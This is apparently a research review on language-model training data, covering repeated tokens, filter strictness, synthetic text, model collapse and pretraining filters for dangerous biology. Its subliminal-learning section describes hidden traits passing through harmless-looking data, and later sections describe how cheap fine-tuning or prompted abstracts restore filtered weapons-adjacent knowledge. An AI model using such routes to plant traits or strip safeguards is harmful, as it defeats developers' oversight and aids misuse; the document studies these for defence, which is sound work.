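
Muennighoff and colleagues studied repeated training text in 2023 and found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They also proposed a formula for how the benefit declines, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) adopts to compare two kinds of language model. If U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes and c a constant fitted to experiments, then:

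effective tokens = U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/c))]

No matter how many times a model is trained on the same text, the repeated text is never worth more than 1 + c times the original amount. Villalobos and colleagues put that maximum between 3 and 15. At the upper end, where c is 14, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth only 10.2 times.

Newer measurements broadly support the figure of four passes but show that it varies. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on different amounts of fresh text and recorded the loss each time. They then trained others on repeated text and looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The value then fell with every further pass. The number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth half as much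 as fresh ones, on average, roughly followed this formula:

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This critical number was four or five for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for models trained on 300. By definition, if the critical number is five, five passes over a text are worth three times as much text, and if it is ten, ten passes are worth 5.5 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues' assumption of a twofold to fivefold gain therefore looks reasonable.

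Training on the same text too many times can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The 2023 formula cannot describe this because it never gives a repeated token a negative value. With the amount of distinct text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Those models are tiny by commercial standards, so any figure for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

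These results matter for filtering, because a stricter filter leaves less text and so forces more rereading. Chai and Xiong compared repeated runs with equally long runs on fresh text and found that repetition adds to the loss as follows:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × parameters / U

If a developer halves the text that passes the filter but keeps the length of the run fixed, so that the model reads the text eight times instead of four, the penalty for repetition becomes about five times as large. At 20 tokens per parameter, it rises from about 0.012 to 0.061 bits per byte, a measure of loss. The experiments could detect differences of 0.002. Halving the text helps only if the remaining half is better by more than this increase. The penalty grows faster for predictable text, which loses value sooner when the model rereads it.

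### How strict a filter can be

The supply of text and the value of rereading together determine how selective a developer can be. The following calculation is an illustration and not a published result. Let N be the number of web tokens available after deduplication, D the number of tokens that the model reads in training, R the largest acceptable number of passes, and s the share of D that comes from somewhere other than the web. The web has to supply D(1 − s) tokens. A filter that keeps a fraction α of the text leaves αN distinct tokens, which can fill at most αNR places in the training run. The keep fraction must therefore satisfy:

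α ≥ D(1 − s) / (RN)

The keep fraction also limits how far a filter can change the character of the text. If the filter keeps a quarter of the text, each surviving page's share of the dataset quadruples, so no kind of page can become more than four times as common. For a keep fraction of α, the limit is 1/α, or log2(1/α) bits, where each bit corresponds to halving the text once. Weighting the pages does not get around this limit, because R caps how often the model may read each one.

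The table gives the limits for a training run of 30 trillion tokens, the size of Microsoft's. The supply figures come from Villalobos and colleagues. The middle two rows assume that 40% of Common Crawl is good enough to use, which is the top of their range.

| Web text available | Passes (R) | Share from elsewhere (s) | Lowest keep fraction | Largest increase for any kind of page | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
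| Common Crawl, 130 trillion tokens | 1 | 0 | 23% | 4.3 times | 2.1 |
| Common Crawl, 130 trillion tokens | 4 | 0.5 | 2.9% | 35 times | 5.1 |
| Usable 40% of Common Crawl, 52 trillion tokens | 1 | 0 | 58% | 1.7 times | 0.8 |
| Usable 40% of Common Crawl, 52 trillion tokens | 4 | 0.5 | 7.2% | 14 times | 3.8 |
| Google's index, 510 trillion tokens | 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 17 times | 4.1 |
| Google's index, 510 trillion tokens | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 136 times | 7.1 |

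If careful explanations by experts make up 2% of the text in Common Crawl, a developer who trains on each text once and has no other sources can raise the explanations' share to at most about 9%. If the developer trains on the explanations four times and gets half of the training text from elsewhere, they could make up about 69% of the web portion. The argument from scarcity is therefore much weaker for a developer who repeats text and has other sources.

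Quality filtering uses up part of this freedom before the developer chooses anything else. The keep fractions of successive filters multiply, so their bits add. If 40% of Common Crawl is usable, the quality filter takes 1.3 of the 2.1 bits in the first row and leaves 0.8 for all other preferences combined. If only 10% is usable, 13 trillion tokens remain, and the developer would have to train on all of them more than twice.

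FineWeb-Edu, the educational dataset described earlier, shows how a strict standard runs into this limit. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, so a model would have to read it about 23 times to complete a 30-trillion-token training run. The looser version has 5.4 trillion tokens and would still require between five and six passes. A developer may have good reasons to prefer the stricter version but be unable to train a large model on it alone.

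The limit can also be stricter for some subjects than for others. Microsoft made more than five passes over its mathematics text and set a limit of eight, so it could have discarded only about another third of that text without exceeding the limit or reducing the total amount of mathematics in training. It needed just over half of its general web text, so it could have been far more selective with that. A developer who wants mathematics in a particular style, free of errors or sloppy proofs, has much less to choose from than one who wants news writing in a particular style.

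The size of the training run matters as much as the supply of text. If training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year and nothing else changed, developers would lose 1.3 bits a year. Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by at most 10% a year, which would restore less than 0.14 bits. Developers can also loosen the limit by combining text extractors, as Li and colleagues did, which increases N, or by having models write training text, as the K2 Team did, which increases s.

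### Leaving something out is cheap

Scarcity of text limits how common a developer can make a kind of text, but it hardly limits what the developer can remove. Dropping 0.1% of a dataset uses 0.0014 bits, and that 0.1% may contain nearly all of the dataset's text on a dangerous subject. Even O'Brien and colleagues' strong biology filter, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, used only 0.13 bits. Every developer in the table has enough text to filter this much.

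The argument from scarcity therefore applies mainly to the bulk of a training set. Most of a web-trained model's training data will be the ordinary writing of people who publish online, with their interests, habits and mistakes. A developer can still delete a narrow subject almost completely if a classifier can find the relevant pages, but this does not guarantee that the model will lack the knowledge.

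Removing something that is spread through much of the text means discarding many pages. Suppose a developer wants only pages that are accurate, civil, closely reasoned and free of deceit. If half of all pages are accurate, half are civil, a quarter are closely reasoned and half are free of deceit, and these properties are independent, one page in 32 meets all four requirements. Selecting those pages takes 5 bits, almost all that the second row of the table allows. In reality the properties probably go together to some extent, so the selection would take fewer bits. But a developer who wants to change the general character of the text will reach the limit long before one who wants to delete a subject.

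Filters can only select from text that already exists. If nobody has described how an AI system should behave in a certain situation, the developer cannot obtain such descriptions by filtering or reweighting web pages, and must have a person or a model write them.

### The case that developers have enough control

A developer may be able to control what a model learns without writing the training text. In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Pope bases his case on developers being able to inspect data, change it and test the result. He calls training data "relatively easy to inspect for issues (as compared to weights)". Anyone with access can search a dataset for a phrase or read a sample of it, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers without obvious meaning. Pope adds that developers have tools to identify which training examples contributed most to a harmful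 behaviour, and that they can test a trained model in millions of situations.

Pope also points out that AI systems are convenient subjects for experiments. Unlike with a child, researchers can restore a model to an earlier state, change one thing and run the experiment again without interference from the first attempt. He also dismisses the worry that AI systems trained on text that makes them copy themselves would spread, and that training data would drift toward such text as a result. He thinks developers' deliberate choices have shaped OpenAI's datasets enormously, while this accidental selection has had almost no influence.

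Pope's case is strongest when combined with the fact that deleting a small part of the data uses only a tiny fraction of a bit. A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour could trace it to a small part of the data, delete that part, train again, and repeat until no unwanted behaviour shows up in tests. After enough rounds, the dataset might serve the developer's purposes nearly as well as one written for them, even though the developer wrote none of it. The claim that selecting text is a weak form of control doesn't account for this possibility.

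Those rounds are hard to carry out at full size, even though data can be much easier to inspect than weights. Thirty trillion tokens are about 24 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day about 550,000 years to read. In practice, people read samples and use classifiers and searches for the rest, which find only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

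Retraining is slow as well. Even the larger Olmo 3 model needed almost seven weeks of pretraining and midtraining, so few developers can retrain many times at that scale. Experiments with small models are quicker, but their results may not carry over, as Microsoft found with its two mixtures. Pope is right that a developer has much more power over a model's data than a parent has over a child's experiences. But for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, much of that power consists of deleting whatever text someone has managed to find.

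### Training in an invented world

The opposite of relying on internet text would be to write everything an AI system learns from. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes something close to this. A simbox is a simulated world in which AI agents grow up, learn and interact without contact with the real one. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, in which agents type commands and receive descriptions of what happens. A more advanced one might resemble the game Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be realistic fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology.

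Cannell wants to use these worlds to test designs for AI agents. Developers would measure how capable each design makes an agent and how much the agent cares about others before giving any agent of that design access to modern knowledge. The agents' behaviour is informative only if they don't know they are being tested, so Cannell wants worlds whose inhabitants lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. He argues that what an agent can do depends completely on its training data. In his example, a genius such as Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE would at best become a Plato, and would more likely become a farmer.

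The developer would have to choose the contents of such a world carefully, including its religions. If agents believed that a god would reward good conduct after death, they might behave well to earn the reward, and the developer would learn little about their motives. Cannell suggests inventing belief systems without judgement after death. Magic would be a puzzle to test the agents' inventiveness, and could include equivalents of nuclear weapons to show what they do with great power. Human writers would design these worlds with the help of language models.

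This would give a developer more control over knowledge than any filter can. A world written by a small team might be rich enough for an agent that learns from about one lifetime of experience. But current language models learn from the writing of an enormous number of people, and recreating that much varied text inside an invented world would mean simulating something close to a whole civilisation. If language models write the world's books and conversations, their training on the web will influence the text and may introduce some modern ideas.

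Under Cannell's plan, too, the agent that people finally use would learn from real-world data, because developers would test their designs in simboxes and then train the chosen one outside. He expects this approach to require little extra work, ideally just one more training run. The authored worlds would give developers evidence about the design, but not control over everything the finished agent had learned.

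*A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* considers training a language model entirely on text written by other models. In the simplest version, every human and AI character would care above all about the welfare of humanity. The essay rejects this version because real people are not like that, and a model trained on it would not understand the people it was supposed to help. It might reject them as impostors or try to change them. The essay instead proposes text in which people lie, steal and seek power, an AI narrator explains what is wrong with their behaviour, and AI characters always behave well. Even a developer who could write every word would therefore have to include much of the bad behaviour already found on the internet.

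## Writing training text instead of selecting it

A developer who can't find suitable text can have a language model, called the generator, write it. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI distinguishes two ways to do this. The generator can rewrite pages that people wrote, or it can write from what it learned in training, starting from little more than a topic. Developers also use generators to produce reasoning traces, the written-out steps leading to an answer.

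### What the developer specifies and what the generator adds

To rephrase web text, a developer chooses the source pages, the generator and a prompt, and the generator writes a new version of each page. DatologyAI asks only for a summary in one of its prompts. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) asked for clear English in the style of Wikipedia in one prompt and for a question-and-answer conversation in another. The new version takes its facts from the page, apart from any that the generator gets wrong or adds, and its wording and choice of details from the generator.

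In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 12 such prompts. For each one, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half from web pages with high scores for educational value. A model trained on those pages alone averaged 11.82 out of 100 on the benchmarks. Adding Wikipedia-style versions raised the average to 13.14, while adding textbook-like extracts of the facts made no difference. The best prompt, which turned each page into a mathematics problem with a worked solution, raised it to 15.31.

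The generator's size mattered less. The score fell to 14.76 when the mathematics problems came from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters instead of one with 1 billion. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion, although 8 billion was better than 3 billion.

To create synthetic textbooks, a developer gives a model a topic, an audience and a structure, and the model supplies all the facts and examples, so there is no source page to check them against. Kang and colleagues drew random keywords from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter model write chapters of about 450 tokens each, often with exercises. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known, and the early ones outperformed web-trained models up to ten times their size. Kang and colleagues note that the Phi-4 developers acknowledged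 weak factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

Training on text written from scratch may help a model little more than training on summaries of existing text. DatologyAI trained one model partly on Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, and another partly on plain summaries of web pages. The Cosmopedia model averaged 47.1% on a suite of benchmarks and the summary model averaged 46.7%, compared with 45.5% for a model trained on the same web pages twice.

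For a reasoning trace, the developer supplies a problem, sometimes with the correct answer or a program that checks answers, and the generator writes the steps. Checking the answer does not guarantee that every step is sound. The mathematics prompt produced similar text. Niklaus and colleagues examined a sample from SmolLM2, the generator whose text gave the best results, and found that only 68% of the sampled outputs contained complete solutions. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that the training text is correct.

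### How large the synthetic share can be

Developers of recent open models already use a great deal of synthetic text, such as the K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. If all the synthetic tokens went into the 20-trillion-token mix from which the developers drew their training data, they made up about 40% of that mix.

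The largest controlled study points to a somewhat lower share. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, varying the synthetic share from zero to 100%. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on unfiltered Common Crawl. At the larger data budgets, a mix with one third rephrased text reached the same loss as Common Crawl alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training, and the best share settled at around 30%. The gain might be smaller over filtered web text, since rephrasing and filtering both remove clutter.

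Textbook text was harder to use. Models trained on a mix that was two thirds textbook text did worse than models trained on web text alone. When the share was one third, models did better than on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens of training, though the advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. For the smallest models and datasets, the best share of textbook text was often below 5%.

Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90% and found a much higher optimum, with the best benchmark scores between 60% and 80%. Even the 10% and 90% mixes beat DCLM, the strongest web dataset they tested, which scored 13.77. The next table gives their results for four prompts with and without original web pages.

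| Form of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| List of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary human text, a measure that favours training on such text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks consisting largely of questions and answers, and their synthetic text often had the same form. They acknowledge that matching a benchmark's format is different from improving data in general. Their models scored lower on two tests of everyday common sense, and adding web pages recovered much of the loss.

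DatologyAI trained the largest models in these comparisons. Its model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40% synthetic and 60% web text, averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for one trained on web text alone. But the company sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also generated the synthetic text from a carefully selected set of pages, while the web-only model trained on a barely filtered set, so better source text may explain part of the difference.

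A small model can be trained entirely on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions before any post-training. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until it was post-trained, and even then it scored more than ten points lower. However, Niklaus and colleagues gave an earlier release of SYNTH a score of 10.03, lower than their educational web pages. None of these experiments shows the limits of synthetic text for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

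### Control over form and control over content

Rephrasing gives a developer a lot of control over the form of the training text. DatologyAI estimates that conversation makes up less than 2.7% of web text. To raise that share to half by selection, a developer would have to make conversation more than 18 times as common. In a 30-trillion-token run, a single pass over Common Crawl allows an increase of only 4.3 times. A generator can turn any page into a conversation, so the developer doesn't have to discard pages that aren't already conversations.

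Synthetic text also increases s, the share of training text from outside the web, and makes poor pages more useful. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of their educational pages with rewritten versions of pages that had scored 0 or 1, the benchmark average rose from 11.82 to 12.99. A developer can therefore filter the original pages more strictly and still have enough text to train on.

Content changes much less. Niklaus and colleagues used their findings to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, and report that its range of topics remains consistent with that of its source, FineWeb. If a page makes a false claim about history, a faithful generator will repeat the claim in a tidy list of questions and answers, where it may look more reliable. A developer who wants different content has to filter the sources, prompt the generator to correct errors, or have it write about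 chosen topics. The last two options depend on the generator's knowledge.

A generator writes from knowledge that also came largely from the web. DatologyAI tested generated training text by having a generator continue partial documents. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of these continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The company cautions that the generator had itself been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. The developer asked for a continuation "in the same style" but had no control over which facts the generator would add.

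Models that generate training text also produce patterns that nobody requested. Given the mathematics prompt, Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with "Problem:". It followed the required format more reliably than SmolLM2, but models trained on its text were weaker, probably because the text was so uniform.

Those instructions may also come from someone other than the model's developer. *Motif 3* used Nemotron collections that include synthetic text, for which NVIDIA had already chosen the sources, prompts and generators.

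### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more surprising way for a generator to influence a model, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often says cats. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student of an owl-loving teacher also brings up owls in answers to everyday questions.

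Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and did not find it between independently initialised models. Their explanation concerns the shared starting point. In a simplified version, the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small vector Δ. On any input, its output then differs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. If a student starts from the same base model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and Δ is:

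Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input is unrelated to cats. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

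In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer even when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. Transfer between different models was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student shared a base model with 160 million parameters, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models required so much training that the students became worse at modelling language.

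In the same experiments, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models and between 5% and 36% in another. Part of the signal can therefore lie in statistics that no reader or classifier would recognise as related to animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports the effect in models that process images, where it grew with the amount of teacher data.

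The risk seems smaller for pretraining than the cat experiment suggests. A new model does not share its starting parameters with the generator, and its developers usually mix in human text. Tang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, and found that models very early in pretraining acquired almost no preference. The danger is greater when a company has one version of a model write post-training examples for another version built on the same base. Pope's argument that developers can inspect data for problems doesn't cover this case, because a harmful trait might pass through examples that look harmless.

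### Repeated training on model output

When each model learns from the output of the one before, rare kinds of text disappear first. If a generator produces some kind of document with probability p, the chance that a sample of n documents contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability of one in a million and a sample of a million, this is about 37%. If the sample contains none, a model trained only on it may never produce such a document, and its successors may not either. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines the resulting decline as model collapse and calls it inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data.

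The outcome depends on whether developers replace the old data or keep it. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n examples, and V is the variance of the estimate from the original human data. If the next generation uses only n synthetic examples, the variance is 2V, then 3V, and so on without limit. If it keeps all earlier data and adds n new examples, the errors build up much more slowly:

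variance = V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≤ (π²/6) × V ≈ 1.64V

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit beyond the simple example. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. Collapse can be avoided even if the human share shrinks toward zero as synthetic text accumulates. *Position* (2025) points out that keeping that share above some fixed level is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse.

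*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its mathematical model, damage persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share falls toward zero, and the damage can be worse in larger models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of real data alone, whereas the replies examine whether errors grow without limit over many generations. An error that levels off at 1.64V is not collapse by the replies' standard, but it is still larger than the error from human data alone.

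These proofs concern simple statistical models and assume that synthetic data is an imperfect copy of real data. But rephrasing adds structure and removes clutter, so rephrased text can be better than its source. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased text caused no decline, while textbook text showed some of the predicted damage, but they tested only one generation. Until someone tests several generations at scale, keeping the original human text is a sensible precaution, and it leaves the developer partly dependent on the internet.

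### A corpus with values from the first token

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose using generators to redesign the whole pretraining corpus. They object that developers now train a model's skills first and add values afterwards, which makes the values easy to remove. They want the text to include values from the first token, so that a model's knowledge is hard to separate from how it should behave.

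Under their plan, the corpus would present everything as the experience of one continuing "I". The opening of *Moby Dick* would follow a sentence in which the "I" mentions reading the book today. The "I" would learn through relationships with people, such as a grandfather who explains forestry and the need to care for the land. Training would also go from simple to difficult material instead of using a random order. A model might learn plain definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and later hard dilemmas in medicine or law.

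Existing models would do the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues accept that people can manipulate these models into behaving badly, but argue that this doesn't matter in a protected setting where nobody is trying to. The teacher model would write according to its values, and the student model trained on that text would absorb them more deeply than the teacher had. The amount of text is probably manageable. Niklaus and colleagues reported a speed of about 33 million tokens per processor-hour for FinePhrase. At that speed, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would take about 18 days on 1,024 processors. But their generator had 1.7 billion parameters, and expressing values consistently across every subject would probably need a far more capable and slower model.

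The essay reports no experiments, so it doesn't test whether training a model on first-person text makes its values last longer. It cites earlier work on pretraining with human preferences as encouraging. Its central claim, that the student would hold the teacher's values more firmly than the teacher does, rests largely on an analogy with raising children. Someone must also choose the values, and Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that customers may prefer a base model they can adapt to many purposes.

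The other findings on synthetic text suggest that putting every document into one voice could produce the uniformity that made Qwen 3's output less useful. The teacher's unnoticed errors and habits would also spread throughout the corpus, along with its values. A fair test would train two models on the same facts, one with the first-person framing and one without, and then try to undo their good behaviour by giving both the same further training.

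## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Deleting a narrow subject from a training set removes very little text, but the developer also needs to know whether the finished model lacks the knowledge. The most direct test is to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare them. This is expensive, and few teams outside the large AI companies have done it. Their results look encouraging for text, but much less so for models of proteins and genomes.

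### A model kept ignorant of dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The filtered datasets were smaller, so training on them took slightly more than one full pass to reach the same total. When the researchers added the classifier in midtraining, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had not. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

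The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. They did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers trained the unfiltered model just long enough for it to get about half the questions right.

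A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options. They then adjust for length and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

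The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On the first version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. So the filtered models had either kept some knowledge or learned general tricks for picking plausible options. Filtering did not appear to harm the models' common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of academic subjects, including high-school and college biology.

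### What ten thousand steps of further training did

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on documents about the target subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, in four separate runs. The filtered models resisted relearning better than the others in almost every comparison, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods.

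Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the text had nothing to do with dangerous biology, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the target subject. Businesses often train open-weight models on their own documents, so a safeguard that disappears under harmless training could fail without anyone trying to defeat it.

In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The results don't support such a strong claim. Summarizing the work in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that further training can improve the filtered model's performance, although it stays well below that of the unfiltered model.

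Ten thousand steps are also cheaper than they may sound. All four runs together took about 17 hours on two processors. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that one run adjusting all of the model's parameters would take close to 10 processor-hours. At five dollars per processor-hour, that is about 50 dollars. The estimate assumes someone already has suitable documents and knows how to train a language model, and the paper notes that some people who might misuse a model have neither.

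The same paper describes the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, which is hard to reconcile with O'Brien's summary. If O'Brien is right, full recovery would take more training than the experiment used. Even ten times as much training would cost only about 500 dollars. Filtering held up far better than the alternatives, but mainly because the alternatives were so easy to remove.

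### Supplying the missing facts, or false ones

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well the filtered models could use missing facts supplied in a prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a layperson would need the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

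Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, so the researchers combined it with filtering. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no model withstood both further training and a helpful passage in the prompt.

The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which may limit how much the model helps. This is reassuring about a single abstract, but less so about an AI system that can search hundreds of papers, work out which ones matter and combine them.

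Besides withholding knowledge from the models, the team tried to teach them falsehoods. Claude rewrote the documents on the target subject in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson was not meant to notice, while the other changed the text radically and kept returning to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the midtraining data because they expected that a model that had learned false biology would be harder to retrain.

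The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them was better than filtering alone. The models often did better on questions about the target subject. Models cannot learn correct facts from false text, so the researchers suspect that it made them familiar with biological language and therefore better at guessing. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced scattered errors rather than a consistent false belief. Anthropic had earlier reported success with a smaller version of the idea, so a more carefully planned set of documents might still work.

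A model might also work out the facts that a filter removed. A commenter on O'Brien's summary argued that general physics and chemistry, together with news reports and fiction, may contain enough pieces to reconstruct them. Preventing that would mean removing those sciences as well or weakening the model's reasoning. The commenter conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of reconstruction. An experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models can't show whether much more capable ones would have the same difficulty.

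### Why a drop of three points is a 33% reduction

In August 2025, the same month as O'Brien and colleagues' work, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes an experiment that aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other companies have said less about such work. OpenAI stated that it filtered the data for its open-weight model with filters made for GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

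Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising dangerous documents, from searching for the names of particular hazards to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document against a written definition. No suitable labelled documents existed, so Claude wrote them. It answered ordinary science questions to produce the harmless examples, and a version that does not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful ones. The researchers compared the classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

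F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, but running it on an entire pretraining set would have cost too much. The researchers instead scanned the data with a much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94. They also tried having Claude check what the small model flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that a high score on the artificial documents Claude had written was a poor guide to which filter would work, because real web pages differ from those documents.

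For each comparison, the team trained one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score, yet Anthropic reports a 33% reduction. The company measures how far each score lies above the 25% that guessing would give:

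remaining performance = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Guessing is a reasonable baseline because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right. If a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model had learned about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7%.

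If the ±0.4-point margins that Anthropic gives for the two scores are independent standard errors, the relative reduction is roughly 33%, give or take 6 points, so the effect is probably real. But the calculation also shows that the unfiltered model had little of the dangerous knowledge to begin with. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that could otherwise answer most of the questions.

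Filtering caused no significant loss in code, prose or general academic knowledge, and the results in mathematics were too noisy to interpret. Filtering too aggressively mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The researchers did not test whether further training could restore the lost knowledge, and recommended that others do.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or deletes whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead, partly because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. A document filter that removed every such phrase would also discard a lot of useful English.

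Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted models that knew little medicine but still understood biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages.

The researchers first needed a classifier that could label tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, and selected 600 features whose descriptions concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score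 on web documents was 0.894.

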